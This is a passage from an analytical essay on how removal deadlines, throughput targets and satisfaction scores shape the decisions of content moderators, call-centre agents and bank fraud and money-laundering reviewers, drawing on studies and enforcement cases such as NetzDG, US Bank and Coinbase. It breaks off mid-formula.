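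The figures rule out the crudest prediction, that platforms would delete whatever anyone reported, but we can't tell from them whether the deleted posts were illegal. Facebook deleted 362 of its 1,704 reported posts, or 21.2%. If only 100 of the reported posts were illegal, at least 262 of the deletions were of legal posts. If 600 were illegal, Facebook left at least 238 of them up.

Twitter received 155 times as many complaints as Facebook, which suggests that the companies were collecting or counting complaints differently. The law also introduced the reporting duty, so there are no reports from before it to use for comparison. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the same first reports, found that they gave no factual basis for re-evaluating NetzDG.

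A later dataset, from the Future of Free Speech project, covers comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube during two weeks in June and July 2023, while NetzDG was still in force. The project collected comments in Germany, France and Sweden and classified the ones that disappeared as legal or illegal. The percentages below come from *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reused the project's data.

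| | Facebook: comments that disappeared | Of these, legal | YouTube: comments that disappeared | Of these, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.2% | 92.1% | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The project argued in Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* that overly strict regulation can suppress legal speech. Legal comments did make up the largest share of disappearances in Germany, the country with the deadline. But Truong and colleagues point out that a comment's author or the person running the page may have deleted it. Platforms also remove plenty of legal material, such as spam, under their own rules. If the deadline had caused widespread over-removal, more comments would probably have disappeared in Germany than elsewhere on both YouTube and Facebook.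 That was true on YouTube, but on Facebook the German rate was half the French rate.

The best evidence about posts that stayed up comes from Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all the public tweets posted in 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than those in languages without a comparable legal duty.

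This suggests that the law did not lead Twitter to delete hate speech aggressively. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the deadline, because the deadline applied only to illegal posts that someone had reported. Many of the hateful tweets may have been legal in Germany, and many may never have been reported. The comparison between languages could also detect only large differences.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the fines had little effect because the authorities used them for failures other than leaving posts up. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints, and later fined Telegram about €5.1 million for lacking a reporting channel and a legal representative in Germany. In the formula, f stayed small because the penalty for leaving a post up was rarely imposed. The researchers also estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' engagement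 with German hate speech for about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine, so it would have had a good reason to hire moderators if it had expected to pay that fine.

### What replaced the German deadline

The EU's Digital Services Act largely superseded NetzDG in 2024. It requires platforms to handle notices "in a timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously" once they know of it, but it sets no deadline in hours. France had tried a 24-hour limit, the Loi Avia, but its Constitutional Council struck the law down in 2020. The judges objected that platforms would have to decide whether a post was illegal before a court had time to rule.

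The United States has since adopted a fixed limit for a much narrower category, intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such an image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* explains. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and the civil penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

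A penalty per violation gives platforms a more direct reason to delete doubtful items than NetzDG did, because each missed request can cost money. But wrong deletions may be less likely, since it is often easier to recognise an intimate image than to decide whether a remark counts as illegal hate speech. Moderators still can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so they have to rely on what the person making the request tells them.

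The early enforcement record doesn't measure over-removal. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary from June, lists reminder letters to at least 15 companies on 11 May and warnings to a dozen unnamed ones on 20 May, without a formal finding against any of them. Orrick also notes that the law requires "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies without making clear what that means. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for them. Those complaints can identify images that platforms should have removed, but not lawful images removed by mistake.

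### The case for fast removal

A correct decision can still achieve very little if it comes late. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tried to measure how much removing posts achieves. They followed 2.6 million Facebook posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023, checking every few hours how many likes, shares and comments each post had and whether it was still up. They used this data to build a model that estimates how much more engagement each post Facebook removed would have received if it had stayed up.

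Facebook's removals prevented only 24% to 30% of predicted engagement because posts get most of their engagement soon after publication, as Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) explains. The median post got half its engagement within three hours. Posts got 83.5% of their engagement within 48 hours, so removing every post at exactly 48 hours would have prevented only about a sixth of it.

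An earlier study found much the same around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) identified 10,811 removed posts from American news sources, and removal had prevented about 21% of their predicted engagement, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook also began taking down older posts. Those removals affected less than 1% of predicted engagement, because almost everyone who was going to react to the posts already had.

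Most of the removed posts in the 2025 study were spam, and likes and comments are only a rough guide to harm. Removing an intimate image after 48 hours may still help a great deal, because the image can hurt the person in it each time someone finds it, even years later. Removing a false election-day rumour a day late could be almost pointless.

Truong and colleagues used platforms' own records of removals of illegal content in the EU in 2024 to estimate the average time from posting to removal. It was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. An average delay below nine hours cut the spread by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, users saw illegal posts only about 60% less often than with no removal. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference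 to how much illegal content was circulating. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, for example that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones.

Legal deadlines can do little to shorten most of this delay, because they start when someone complains. Platforms mostly reported median response times below 24 hours in 2024, so much of the delay must have come before anyone reported or detected the post. If a post stays up for 31 days and the platform spends the last day dealing with a complaint, an instant response would only reduce the total to 30 days. TikTok's average delay for intimate images shared without consent was six days from posting, and the American 48-hour limit covers only the time after someone requests removal.

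Platforms can also become faster without giving moderators less time per post. In the Facebook study, the top 1% of English-language posts received 58% of all engagement, so reaching those posts early matters far more than speeding up every decision. Tonneau and colleagues found that automatic classifiers were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that the software scored highest. Human moderators could review those tweets first, without rushing.

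Truong and colleagues suggest removing only the obvious cases immediately and reducing the visibility of posts that need more thought while someone investigates. This would limit the harm from a slow decision without forcing a quick one. But moderators would have to be willing to do it, and on the Indian platform reducing a post's visibility took twice as many steps as removing it.

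## Call centres that reward short calls or satisfied customers

Call centres time every call to the second, so researchers can study what agents do without relying on interviews. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) analyses a full year of calls to a small call centre at an Israeli bank. In 1999 about 450,000 callers asked to speak to an agent, and the centre never had more than 13 regular agents and five internet specialists on duty.

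### Calls that lasted under ten seconds

From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents took lasted less than ten seconds. The manager found that in most of them, agents had hung up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and the share fell to 2% in November and December. Agents took roughly 24,000 to 32,000 calls a month, so if hang-ups explain the whole drop, agents had been hanging up on about 1,200 to 1,600 callers a month.

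Hanging up on customers also improves the usual measures. Suppose an agent takes 95 proper calls averaging 200 seconds and hangs up on five more customers after five seconds each. The agent's average handle time falls to about 190 seconds, and the call count rises to 100. Brown and colleagues remark that agents in the industry often hang up on customers because incentive schemes overemphasise short calls or the number of calls. They didn't test whether the bank's agents had such an incentive, and the only motive the manager identified was rest.

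In the online experiment reported in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, participants played call-centre agents who could keep trying to solve a request or transfer it. They earned a bonus for each request they solved, and some paid a penalty for each transfer. The incentives generally worked well, but participants overreacted to the penalty and kept too many requests. Reviewers in Phoenix who were unsure about a post faced a similar choice between guessing and asking an expert.

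When a target rises, workers may do bad work in retaliation rather than to meet the target. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020), in *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, studied an American sales call centre that cut pay by raising two sales targets. Some agents left, and others generated abnormally high refunds. The company believed these agents were deliberately selling customers the wrong items, and the researchers present evidence for this. Because the refunds also cost the agents money, their behaviour looks more like retaliation than gaming.

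### A bonus for being recommended

*Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) uses a change in bonuses at a telephone company's Dutch call centre to estimate the effect of a satisfaction measure. The study followed 388 agents from July 2010 to December 2011. Until March 2011, team leaders graded agents once a year, usually giving most weight to average handle time and customer satisfaction. From April, the company paid a quarterly bonus based only on how willing customers were to recommend the company. The bonus was 0, 4.8, 8, 10 or 12% of the quarter's wages, depending on which thresholds the agent passed, and agents could check their score at any time.

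The company called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were, based on the call, to recommend it to family and friends. Customers who answered 9 or 10 counted as promoters, and those who answered 0 to 6 counted as detractors. Answers of 7 or 8 counted as neither. The net promoter score is

(promoters − detractors) / all customers who answered

The net promoter score runs from −1 to 1, and Clemens and Sauermann rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Before the bonus, 21.3% of customers were promoters and 43.6% were detractors, which gives a score of −0.22, or 0.39 after rescaling.

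Agents couldn't tell which customers the company would call, so they couldn't save their best service for them. But the formula makes some customers worth more effort than others. Moving a customer from 6 to 7 raises the score as much as moving one from 8 to 9, while moving a furious customer from 0 to 5 doesn't change it. The question is also about the company, so an agent who correctly tells a customer that a bill is due may get a low mark.

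Luck matters a lot as well. Agents needed at least 60 rated calls in a quarter to qualify for the personal bonus. With the shares above, the standard error of the rescaled score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

½ × √(0.213 + 0.436 − 0.223²) / √60 ≈ 0.05

The lowest two bonus thresholds were 0.05 apart and the others 0.025 apart. An agent with 60 ratings could therefore move up or down one or even two bonus levels without any change in service. Halving the standard error would take 240 ratings.

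### How the researchers isolated the effect

Some agents didn't qualify for the personal bonus. New staff on probation, agency workers and people with short hours received a bonus based on their whole department's score instead. This gave Clemens and Sauermann a comparison group. In its simplest form, their estimate is

(change among eligible agents) − (change among agents who never became eligible)

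Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a price rise that annoyed customers.

Agents became eligible for the bonus in different months, as they finished probation or moved to regular contracts. This can distort the result of the standard regression, which partly compares newly eligible agents with agents who were already eligible. Suppose the bonus makes an agent's calls ten seconds longer at first and 30 seconds longer by the third month. If a second agent becomes eligible in that third month, the second agent's calls lengthen by ten seconds, while the first agent's have lengthened by another 20. Comparing the two makes the bonus appear to shorten the second agent's calls by ten seconds.

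Clemens and Sauermann avoided this with a method that Sun and Abraham published in 2021. It groups agents by the month they became eligible, compares each group only with agents who never became eligible, and averages the results across groups and months.

| | Change in score (0 to 1) | Change in average call length |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | −0.008 | +25.5 seconds* |
| More skilled half | +0.051* | +1.3 seconds |
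| Less skilled half | −0.037 | +37.7 seconds* |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.*

The personal bonus didn't measurably raise the average score. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about four points out of 100 to a gain of about three. Calls lasted about 25 seconds longer, an 8% increase on the usual five and a half minutes.

Across the whole sample, the score rose from about 0.39 before April 2011 to 0.42 afterwards, but agents eligible for the personal bonus did not improve more than the others. A simple before-and-after comparison would have misleadingly suggested that the personal bonus caused the improvement. The departmental bonus used the same score and may have encouraged everyone, so the estimates cover only the extra effect of making the bonus personal.

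### Why calls grew longer, and for whom

The longer calls fit the multitask argument, since the company had stopped paying for speed. Agents may have taken more care with customers, or they may just have stopped hurrying. Clemens and Sauermann can't tell which, because they didn't measure how accurate the answers were or what agents granted customers.

The estimate for call length is also less certain than the one for satisfaction. The method assumes that without the personal bonus, both groups would have changed in parallel, but in some earlier months their call lengths were already moving apart. A second estimator showed no significant gap in the six months before eligibility and gave similar results. Some agents got a regular contract at the same time as the personal bonus, and the job security could also have made them less hurried. When the researchers left these agents out, the effect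 on call length did not shrink.

More skilled agents appear to have responded by raising their score about five points out of 100, or 11%, with no change in call length. Less skilled agents took 11% longer per call without improving their score. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that the thresholds were within reach for the first group but took too much effort for the second, or that less skilled agents tried to improve but didn't know how to use the extra time to give better service. When they split agents into quarters by skill, only the top quarter improved.

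The way they measured skill may explain part of this pattern. They ranked agents by their scores and call lengths in the six months before the bonus, and agents who rank high partly through luck tend to fall back later. Agents who never became eligible had fewer rated calls, so luck probably played a larger part in their ranking. If the high-ranked ineligible agents fell back further, the high-ranked eligible agents would seem to improve by comparison, and the reverse would happen among low-ranked agents. The paper's checks change the ranking method, but every version uses results from before the bonus. The estimates for all agents don't use the ranking, so this problem doesn't affect them.

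Staff turnover adds more uncertainty. More than 60% of the agents left before the study ended, including 139 who left before the bonus began. Among agents observed both before and after the change, the gain for the more skilled half was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

### Waiting times that improve by definition

The Dutch company's score depended on what agents did, but managers can also improve a figure by choosing what to count. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, set a goal of reducing its average speed of answer, the mean time that callers wait on hold. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the agency offers to call people back so they can hang up. It counts everyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

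In September 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) reported an average wait of seven minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited an hour and two minutes, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Over the full fiscal year, employees served 23.8 million callers by callback and 9.3 million who had stayed on hold, and the reported average wait was 15 minutes. Including the time people waited for callbacks, 108.6 minutes on average, raises that figure to about 93 minutes.

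Waiting for a callback is better than waiting on hold, so the agency has a reason to report the two separately, but callers still have to wait for an answer. The agency published callback waits on its website in the spring of 2025 and took them down in July. The averages also left out about 25 million calls that ended without service, including callbacks the agency cancelled when staff hadn't made them by the end of the day.

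The inspector general nevertheless found the published figures accurate, because recalculating them from the agency's own data and definitions gave the same results. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average wait also fell from 51 minutes to 19 on hold, and from 109 minutes to 62 for a callback. The inspector general credited a new phone system and staff reassignments. From July, about 1,000 employees a day moved from local offices to the phones, and the auditors didn't check how this affected service at those offices.

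The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, reported an average wait of three minutes for the 2024 tax filing season, but it counted only 33 main lines, which handled about two thirds of answered calls. Callers to its other lines waited 17 to 19 minutes, the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) found in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025). Across all lines, the average was eight minutes during the season and 12 over the full year.

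The IRS also counts each transfer as a new call. If a taxpayer waits ten minutes, reaches the wrong department and waits another ten, the average includes two ten-minute waits instead of one 20-minute wait. Staff transferred about a third of calls without resolving them. TIGTA recommended publishing year-round wait times for all lines with live staff, but the IRS refused, saying that figures for over a hundred lines would confuse the public.

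The Canada Revenue Agency, Canada's tax authority, once aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. It met this target by blocking many calls before they reached an agent or even the automated service, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). In 2019–20 the agency relaxed the target to 65% of calls within 15 minutes. It has met the new target in only one year since, and in 2024–25 it answered 18% of calls within that time.

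Content platforms could lower their published response times in similar ways. A platform might start timing only when a report reaches a human reviewer, or leave out reports that it closes automatically. Its published times would fall even if users waited just as long and reviewers made the same decisions.

### When accuracy counts for 9%

The Canadian audit also lists what goes into an agent's performance score. Average handle time and keeping to the schedule count for 22.5% each, while the completeness and accuracy of answers count for 9%. An agent who gave callers wrong answers but got full marks for everything else could therefore score 91%.

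The auditors phoned the agency between February and May 2025 with general tax questions. Agents answered business tax and benefits questions correctly a little over half the time, but only 17% of their answers about individual taxes were accurate. The agency had been reporting accuracy and call quality rates above 87%. General questions make up about a fifth of the calls that agents answer. Agents did much better on questions about a caller's own account. In a sample of recordings, 93% of their answers to such questions about individual taxes were accurate.

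The agency's own evaluators missed some of the problems. In the audit's sample of their checks, they had rated every business tax call accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but thought only half were complete. One evaluator marked a call accurate after assessing one answer, though the agent's other answers were wrong. The sample contained only 51 evaluations across three subjects, so the percentages are uncertain. But careless checking can inflate accuracy scores here, as it could in Phoenix.

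The auditors didn't test whether the 22.5% weight for handle time caused the wrong answers, and they had no group of agents with different weights to compare. Calls had also grown from about ten minutes in 2019–20 to 16 minutes in 2024–25, so agents were not obviously rushing. The agency told a parliamentary committee that it accepted the findings (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025).

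Satisfaction scores wouldn't have revealed the errors either. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered less than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to get through. Complaints about the service had risen by 145% in three years. Even a perfect survey would have trouble measuring accuracy, because people who phone to ask about a tax rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

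A later American audit shows how hard it is to find the cause of bad calls. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) reports that auditors listened to 200 recorded calls and judged 52 of them below standard. They found 22 cases of calls that dropped or that staff disconnected or failed to transfer, 20 of excessive holds and 14 of inaccurate information. In five cases, the IRS representative disconnected the call before resolving the caller's problem.

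Those five calls resemble the hang-ups at the Israeli bank, but the auditors didn't establish why they happened. IRS managers said disconnected calls could result from system faults, human error or representatives hanging up deliberately. For the other problems, they cited poor training, inexperience, complex questions, high turnover and staff who didn't follow guidance. Neither the managers nor the auditors blamed targets.

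### When the person being checked fills in the survey

None of these call-centre studies tested whether satisfaction scores led staff to bend rules. That concern has come up in American hospitals, where a patient survey that affected payments included questions about pain management. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions From HCAHPS Survey* (2016) reported that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, removed those questions from its payment formula to eliminate any financial pressure to overprescribe.

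AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* describes a study of Michigan hospitals that found no correlation between their pain scores and how many opioids they prescribed after surgery. Hospitals may therefore have had less to gain from overprescribing than critics feared, but a doctor who wrongly believed that more opioids would raise the score could still have prescribed more.

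Experiments with financial auditors, who check a company's accounts, come closer to a test, because the company's managers can influence whether the auditors keep the work. Aghazadeh and Hoang (2020), in *How does audit firm emphasis on client relationship quality influence auditors' inferences*, studied how auditors respond when a client tries to persuade them. Hoang describes an earlier presentation of the research. In the experiment, auditors with about three years' experience had to decide how far to question a client about when it had recorded revenue. Those who knew the client would fill in a satisfaction survey were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, but were also reluctant to ask for better evidence.

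*Persuasion by CFOs Could Spur Faulty Audits* (2015), an article on the experiment, adds that auditors responded to persuasive language by seeking stronger evidence only when they were under less pressure to please the client. Auditors facing the survey still noticed the problem but did less about it, so the survey changed how they carried out a check rather than making them more gullible. The experiment used a hypothetical case, though, and doesn't show that they approved false accounts.

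Other research suggests that the effect depends on how firms apply the pressure. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* reports that auditors who felt closer to a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, but those who thought the client was pushing too hard and threatening their independence pushed back. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge Management's Preferred Accounting* describes another experiment, in which auditors who were doing well on client service challenged managers less when the firm presented good service as a sign of commitment. The difference disappeared when the firm presented it as progress towards a goal.

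### Who rates an enforcement decision

A caller with a billing question and the agent who answers it mostly want the same thing, unlike a user who has broken a rule and the moderator who has to remove the post. If that user rates the decision, enforcing the rule lowers the moderator's satisfaction score.

Suppose a platform scores moderators with the Dutch company's formula, and users always answer 9 or 10 if their post stays up and between 0 and 6 if it comes down. On the 0-to-1 version, a moderator's score is then the share of posts they leave up. If 20 posts in 100 break the rules, a moderator who decides every case correctly scores 0.80, while one who removes nothing scores 1. Real users would be less predictable, but the incentive would still favour false negatives.

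The direction reverses if the platform surveys the people who report posts, because most of them want the post gone. Removing everything they report would please them but produce false positives. Surveying both sides doesn't solve this, since the group that answers more often has more influence on the score, and people who saw a harmful post but never reported it would not be surveyed.

It might be fairer to compare moderators only on ratings from users who got the same outcome. Among users whose posts were removed, higher ratings could reflect a clearer explanation or a more polite message. But moderators could still raise their ratings in this group by leaving up borderline posts, whose authors are the most likely to be angry about a removal.

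## Bank teams that review fraud and money-laundering alerts

US law forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported for possible money laundering, so these customers can't appeal or leave a bad rating as a user whose post is removed can. Regulators do much of the checking of banks' decisions instead, and most of what outsiders know about how alerts are reviewed comes from cases that regulators brought against banks and similar companies.

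### How an alert becomes a report

Banks use software that monitors customers' transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual. The *Consent Order* (2023) between the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase describes a typical trigger, in which a customer who normally moves small sums suddenly starts moving much larger ones. Customers with a low risk rating can often move more money before they trigger an alert.

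An analyst then examines the account and may send questions to the branch that handles it. The analyst either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that passes these reports to investigators. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. Closing an alert that meets this test is a false negative, and reporting one that doesn't is a false positive.

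The bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to joint guidance from FinCEN and the US banking regulators (FinCEN, 2025). This deadline covers the whole case, as Germany's 24-hour limit for social networks did. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) cites a FinCEN estimate that filing a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.

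### US Bank fits its alerts to its staff

US Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of 2009 to 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes how the bank kept their workload down. The bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the statement as true in a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement, so it is better evidence than a regulator's findings that a company doesn't admit.

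The bank's monitoring software had two parts. The "Security Blanket" gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. "Queries" were rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. The bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than an alert for every transaction above a certain score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

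Under a cap, a transaction needs a higher score to raise an alert as the bank's business grows. If 1,000 transactions look risky one month and 2,000 the next, a cap of 500 sends investigators half of the first group and a quarter of the second. The bank usually said it cut the number so that investigators could concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have made sense if investigators had reviewed all the Query alerts, but the bank also capped the six of its 22 Queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013 its wire-transfer Queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

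Another rule stopped Queries from raising a new alert on any account with one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

A throughput target pushes reviewers to get through the queue faster, whereas US Bank's cap limited the number of alerts to what its investigators had time to review. The investigators could have decided every alert they reviewed correctly, and received a perfect agreement score from an auditor, while the bank still missed reports because nobody opened the other alerts.

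### What the bank found below the cap

The bank knew about these missed reports because, from at least 2007, it had investigators review samples of alerts that fell just below the cut-off. The cut-off would have been reasonable if they had rarely found anything to report. The table compares these tests with two later checks.

| Check | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own tests, to October 2009 | 47 items just below the cut-off | 17 led to reports (36%) |
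| Bank's own tests, year to November 2011 | Samples from four Queries | 30% to 80% led to reports, depending on the Query |
| Outside consultant, about 2014 | 68 accounts below the limits in 2013 | 26 had no reasonable explanation (38%) |
| Look-back after a 2015 order | 24,179 new alerts | 2,121 reports (about 9 per 100 alerts) |

The bank's anti-money-laundering officer put the first result at 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly have been between 24% and 50%. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50% for the year to November 2011. At that rate, every two extra alerts would have produced one more report.

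The 50% doesn't apply to every alert the bank suppressed, because the tests covered alerts just below the cut-off, which were probably the most suspicious of those the bank ignored. The look-back covered far more transactions and also examined other failures, such as Western Union transfers by people who weren't the bank's customers. Its yield was about a quarter of that in the 2009 tests.

Only some of the 2,121 late reports directly measure what the caps missed. A look-back at capped alerts between July 2012 and June 2014 produced 987 reports, covering transactions worth over $220 million. A separate look-back at Queries in 2015 and 2016 produced another 541, worth over $90 million. The rest concerned high-risk customers, cash services and Western Union. But each look-back examined only six months of a problem that had lasted for years, so the total number of missed reports must have been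 higher.

Committee members who saw the test results wanted to lower the cut-offs but lacked the investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped testing because, according to the minutes, most of the customers below the cut-offs would eventually move above them. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had moved above them.

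A new officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap after arriving in July 2012. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a fixed score, chosen so that the software would still produce about 500 alerts a month. The caps on Queries lasted until 2014. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff, and bank officials hid the practice from the OCC.

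U.S. Bancorp and the bank agreed to penalties totaling $613 million from four US authorities, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on its monitoring and increased its compliance staff by 156%. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

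### An alert closed one day too early

The Justice Department's statement also describes how one alert was reviewed. In April 2011, the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account associated with the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business through the bank. An analyst found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 and a series of $50,000 payments from Tucker's lending companies. On 27 May, the analyst sent the branch a list of questions to answer by 2 June.

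A branch employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". On 6 June the analyst sent the questions to another division. With no answer and the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report. Tucker's relationship manager replied on 7 June but did not explain the withdrawals.

The deadline was meant to get reports filed sooner, but an analyst could also meet it by closing the alert, which was less work. The lack of an explanation could itself have been a reason to report, since a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose is reportable. The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the decision, although the statement doesn't give the analyst's own reason. A court convicted Tucker of racketeering, fraud and money laundering in 2017.

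### Coinbase clears 100,000 alerts

Coinbase let its alerts pile up, whereas US Bank had suppressed them. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times those in January 2020, and by the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. It filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after learning of the activity.

Coinbase told NYDFS that it would clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" it. By March, its own quality reviews had found serious problems with some of the contractors' work. In April, Coinbase reported that the backlog was gone. In May, it hired an audit firm to check three contractors, apparently companies, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts.

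More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one type failed, and Coinbase decided to review all of that contractor's roughly 11,000 alerts again. A second contractor had a 73% failure rate on one type of alert, and Coinbase also decided to repeat its roughly 41,000 reviews. In total, Coinbase had to redo at least the first stage of about 52,000 reviews, half the size of the original backlog.

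These failure rates don't measure how many decisions were wrong. An analyst can fail a quality check by leaving out a step or a note and still reach the right outcome, and NYDFS doesn't report how many of the repeated reviews ended differently. The 96% and 73% rates each cover only one type of alert, so we can't multiply them by the total number of alerts each contractor cleared. NYDFS did find examples of possible money laundering, drug trafficking and child sexual abuse activity that Coinbase had missed at first because of the backlog.

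It's also unclear how much the rush was to blame. If 1,000 people had shared 100,000 alerts equally from January to March, each would have handled fewer than two per working day. The real load was probably heavier, because new alerts kept arriving and some people may have worked for only part of that time. But NYDFS mainly criticises the lack of supervision and the training, which Coinbase couldn't provide properly to so many people. Coinbase had promised to clear the queue by a set date, and each reviewed alert shortens the queue by one, however well the analyst reviewed it.

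The findings come from a settlement, but Coinbase acknowledged failures in how it checked customers and monitored transactions. It agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on improving compliance. NYDFS credited it for cooperating and hiring new senior staff.

### A filter replaces Bank of America's investigators

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid cards. When cardholders reported that someone had taken money from their account, federal law gave the bank ten business days to investigate. The bank could take 45 days if it credited the disputed amount in the meantime, or 90 for some transactions, such as card payments in shops. Until September 2020, its investigation could include comparing where a withdrawal was made with where the cardholder lived, checking cash-machine footage or contacting the cardholder.

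Claims surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank switched to an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). If a claim met any one of them, the bank denied it without further investigation and normally froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

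By the CFPB's definition, the bank wrongly denied about 188,000 claims this way before it stopped relying on the filter alone in June 2021. The order doesn't include a count of the fraudulent claims that the filter correctly caught, so we can't calculate what share of its denials were false positives.

The bank also ran the filter on old claims from California. It reversed more than 11,000 payments that it had made after investigating, so the two methods gave opposite results on the same claims. The CFPB doesn't say how many of the original decisions were right, but a customer who had been told that a claim was settled could lose the money again without any new evidence.

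Getting an account unfrozen was difficult too. Until March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians to the state's employment agency to prove their identity again. That agency resolved only 1% of its incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through politicians, lawyers or the media. Some customers went months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

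The bank faced a lot of real fraud. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes identity theft against legitimate cardholders, as well as criminals who obtained benefits and then filed false claims for more. A filter could have helped investigators decide which claims to examine first. The CFPB objected because the bank used its filter to decide claims without investigating them.

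The CFPB's findings against Bank of America are weaker evidence than the facts U.S. Bancorp accepted, because Bank of America settled without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and OCC (2022) announced a separate $125 million penalty for failing to investigate and resolve claims adequately. Both agencies ordered the bank to compensate customers. The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

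### Why banks may report too much

US Bank filed too few reports, but penalties for missed reports can also push a bank to file too many. Takáts models how filing too many makes the reports less useful. In the model, a bank examines a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government investigates some transactions and can take the report into account. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

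A bank that has examined a transaction will report it when

p × I × F > c

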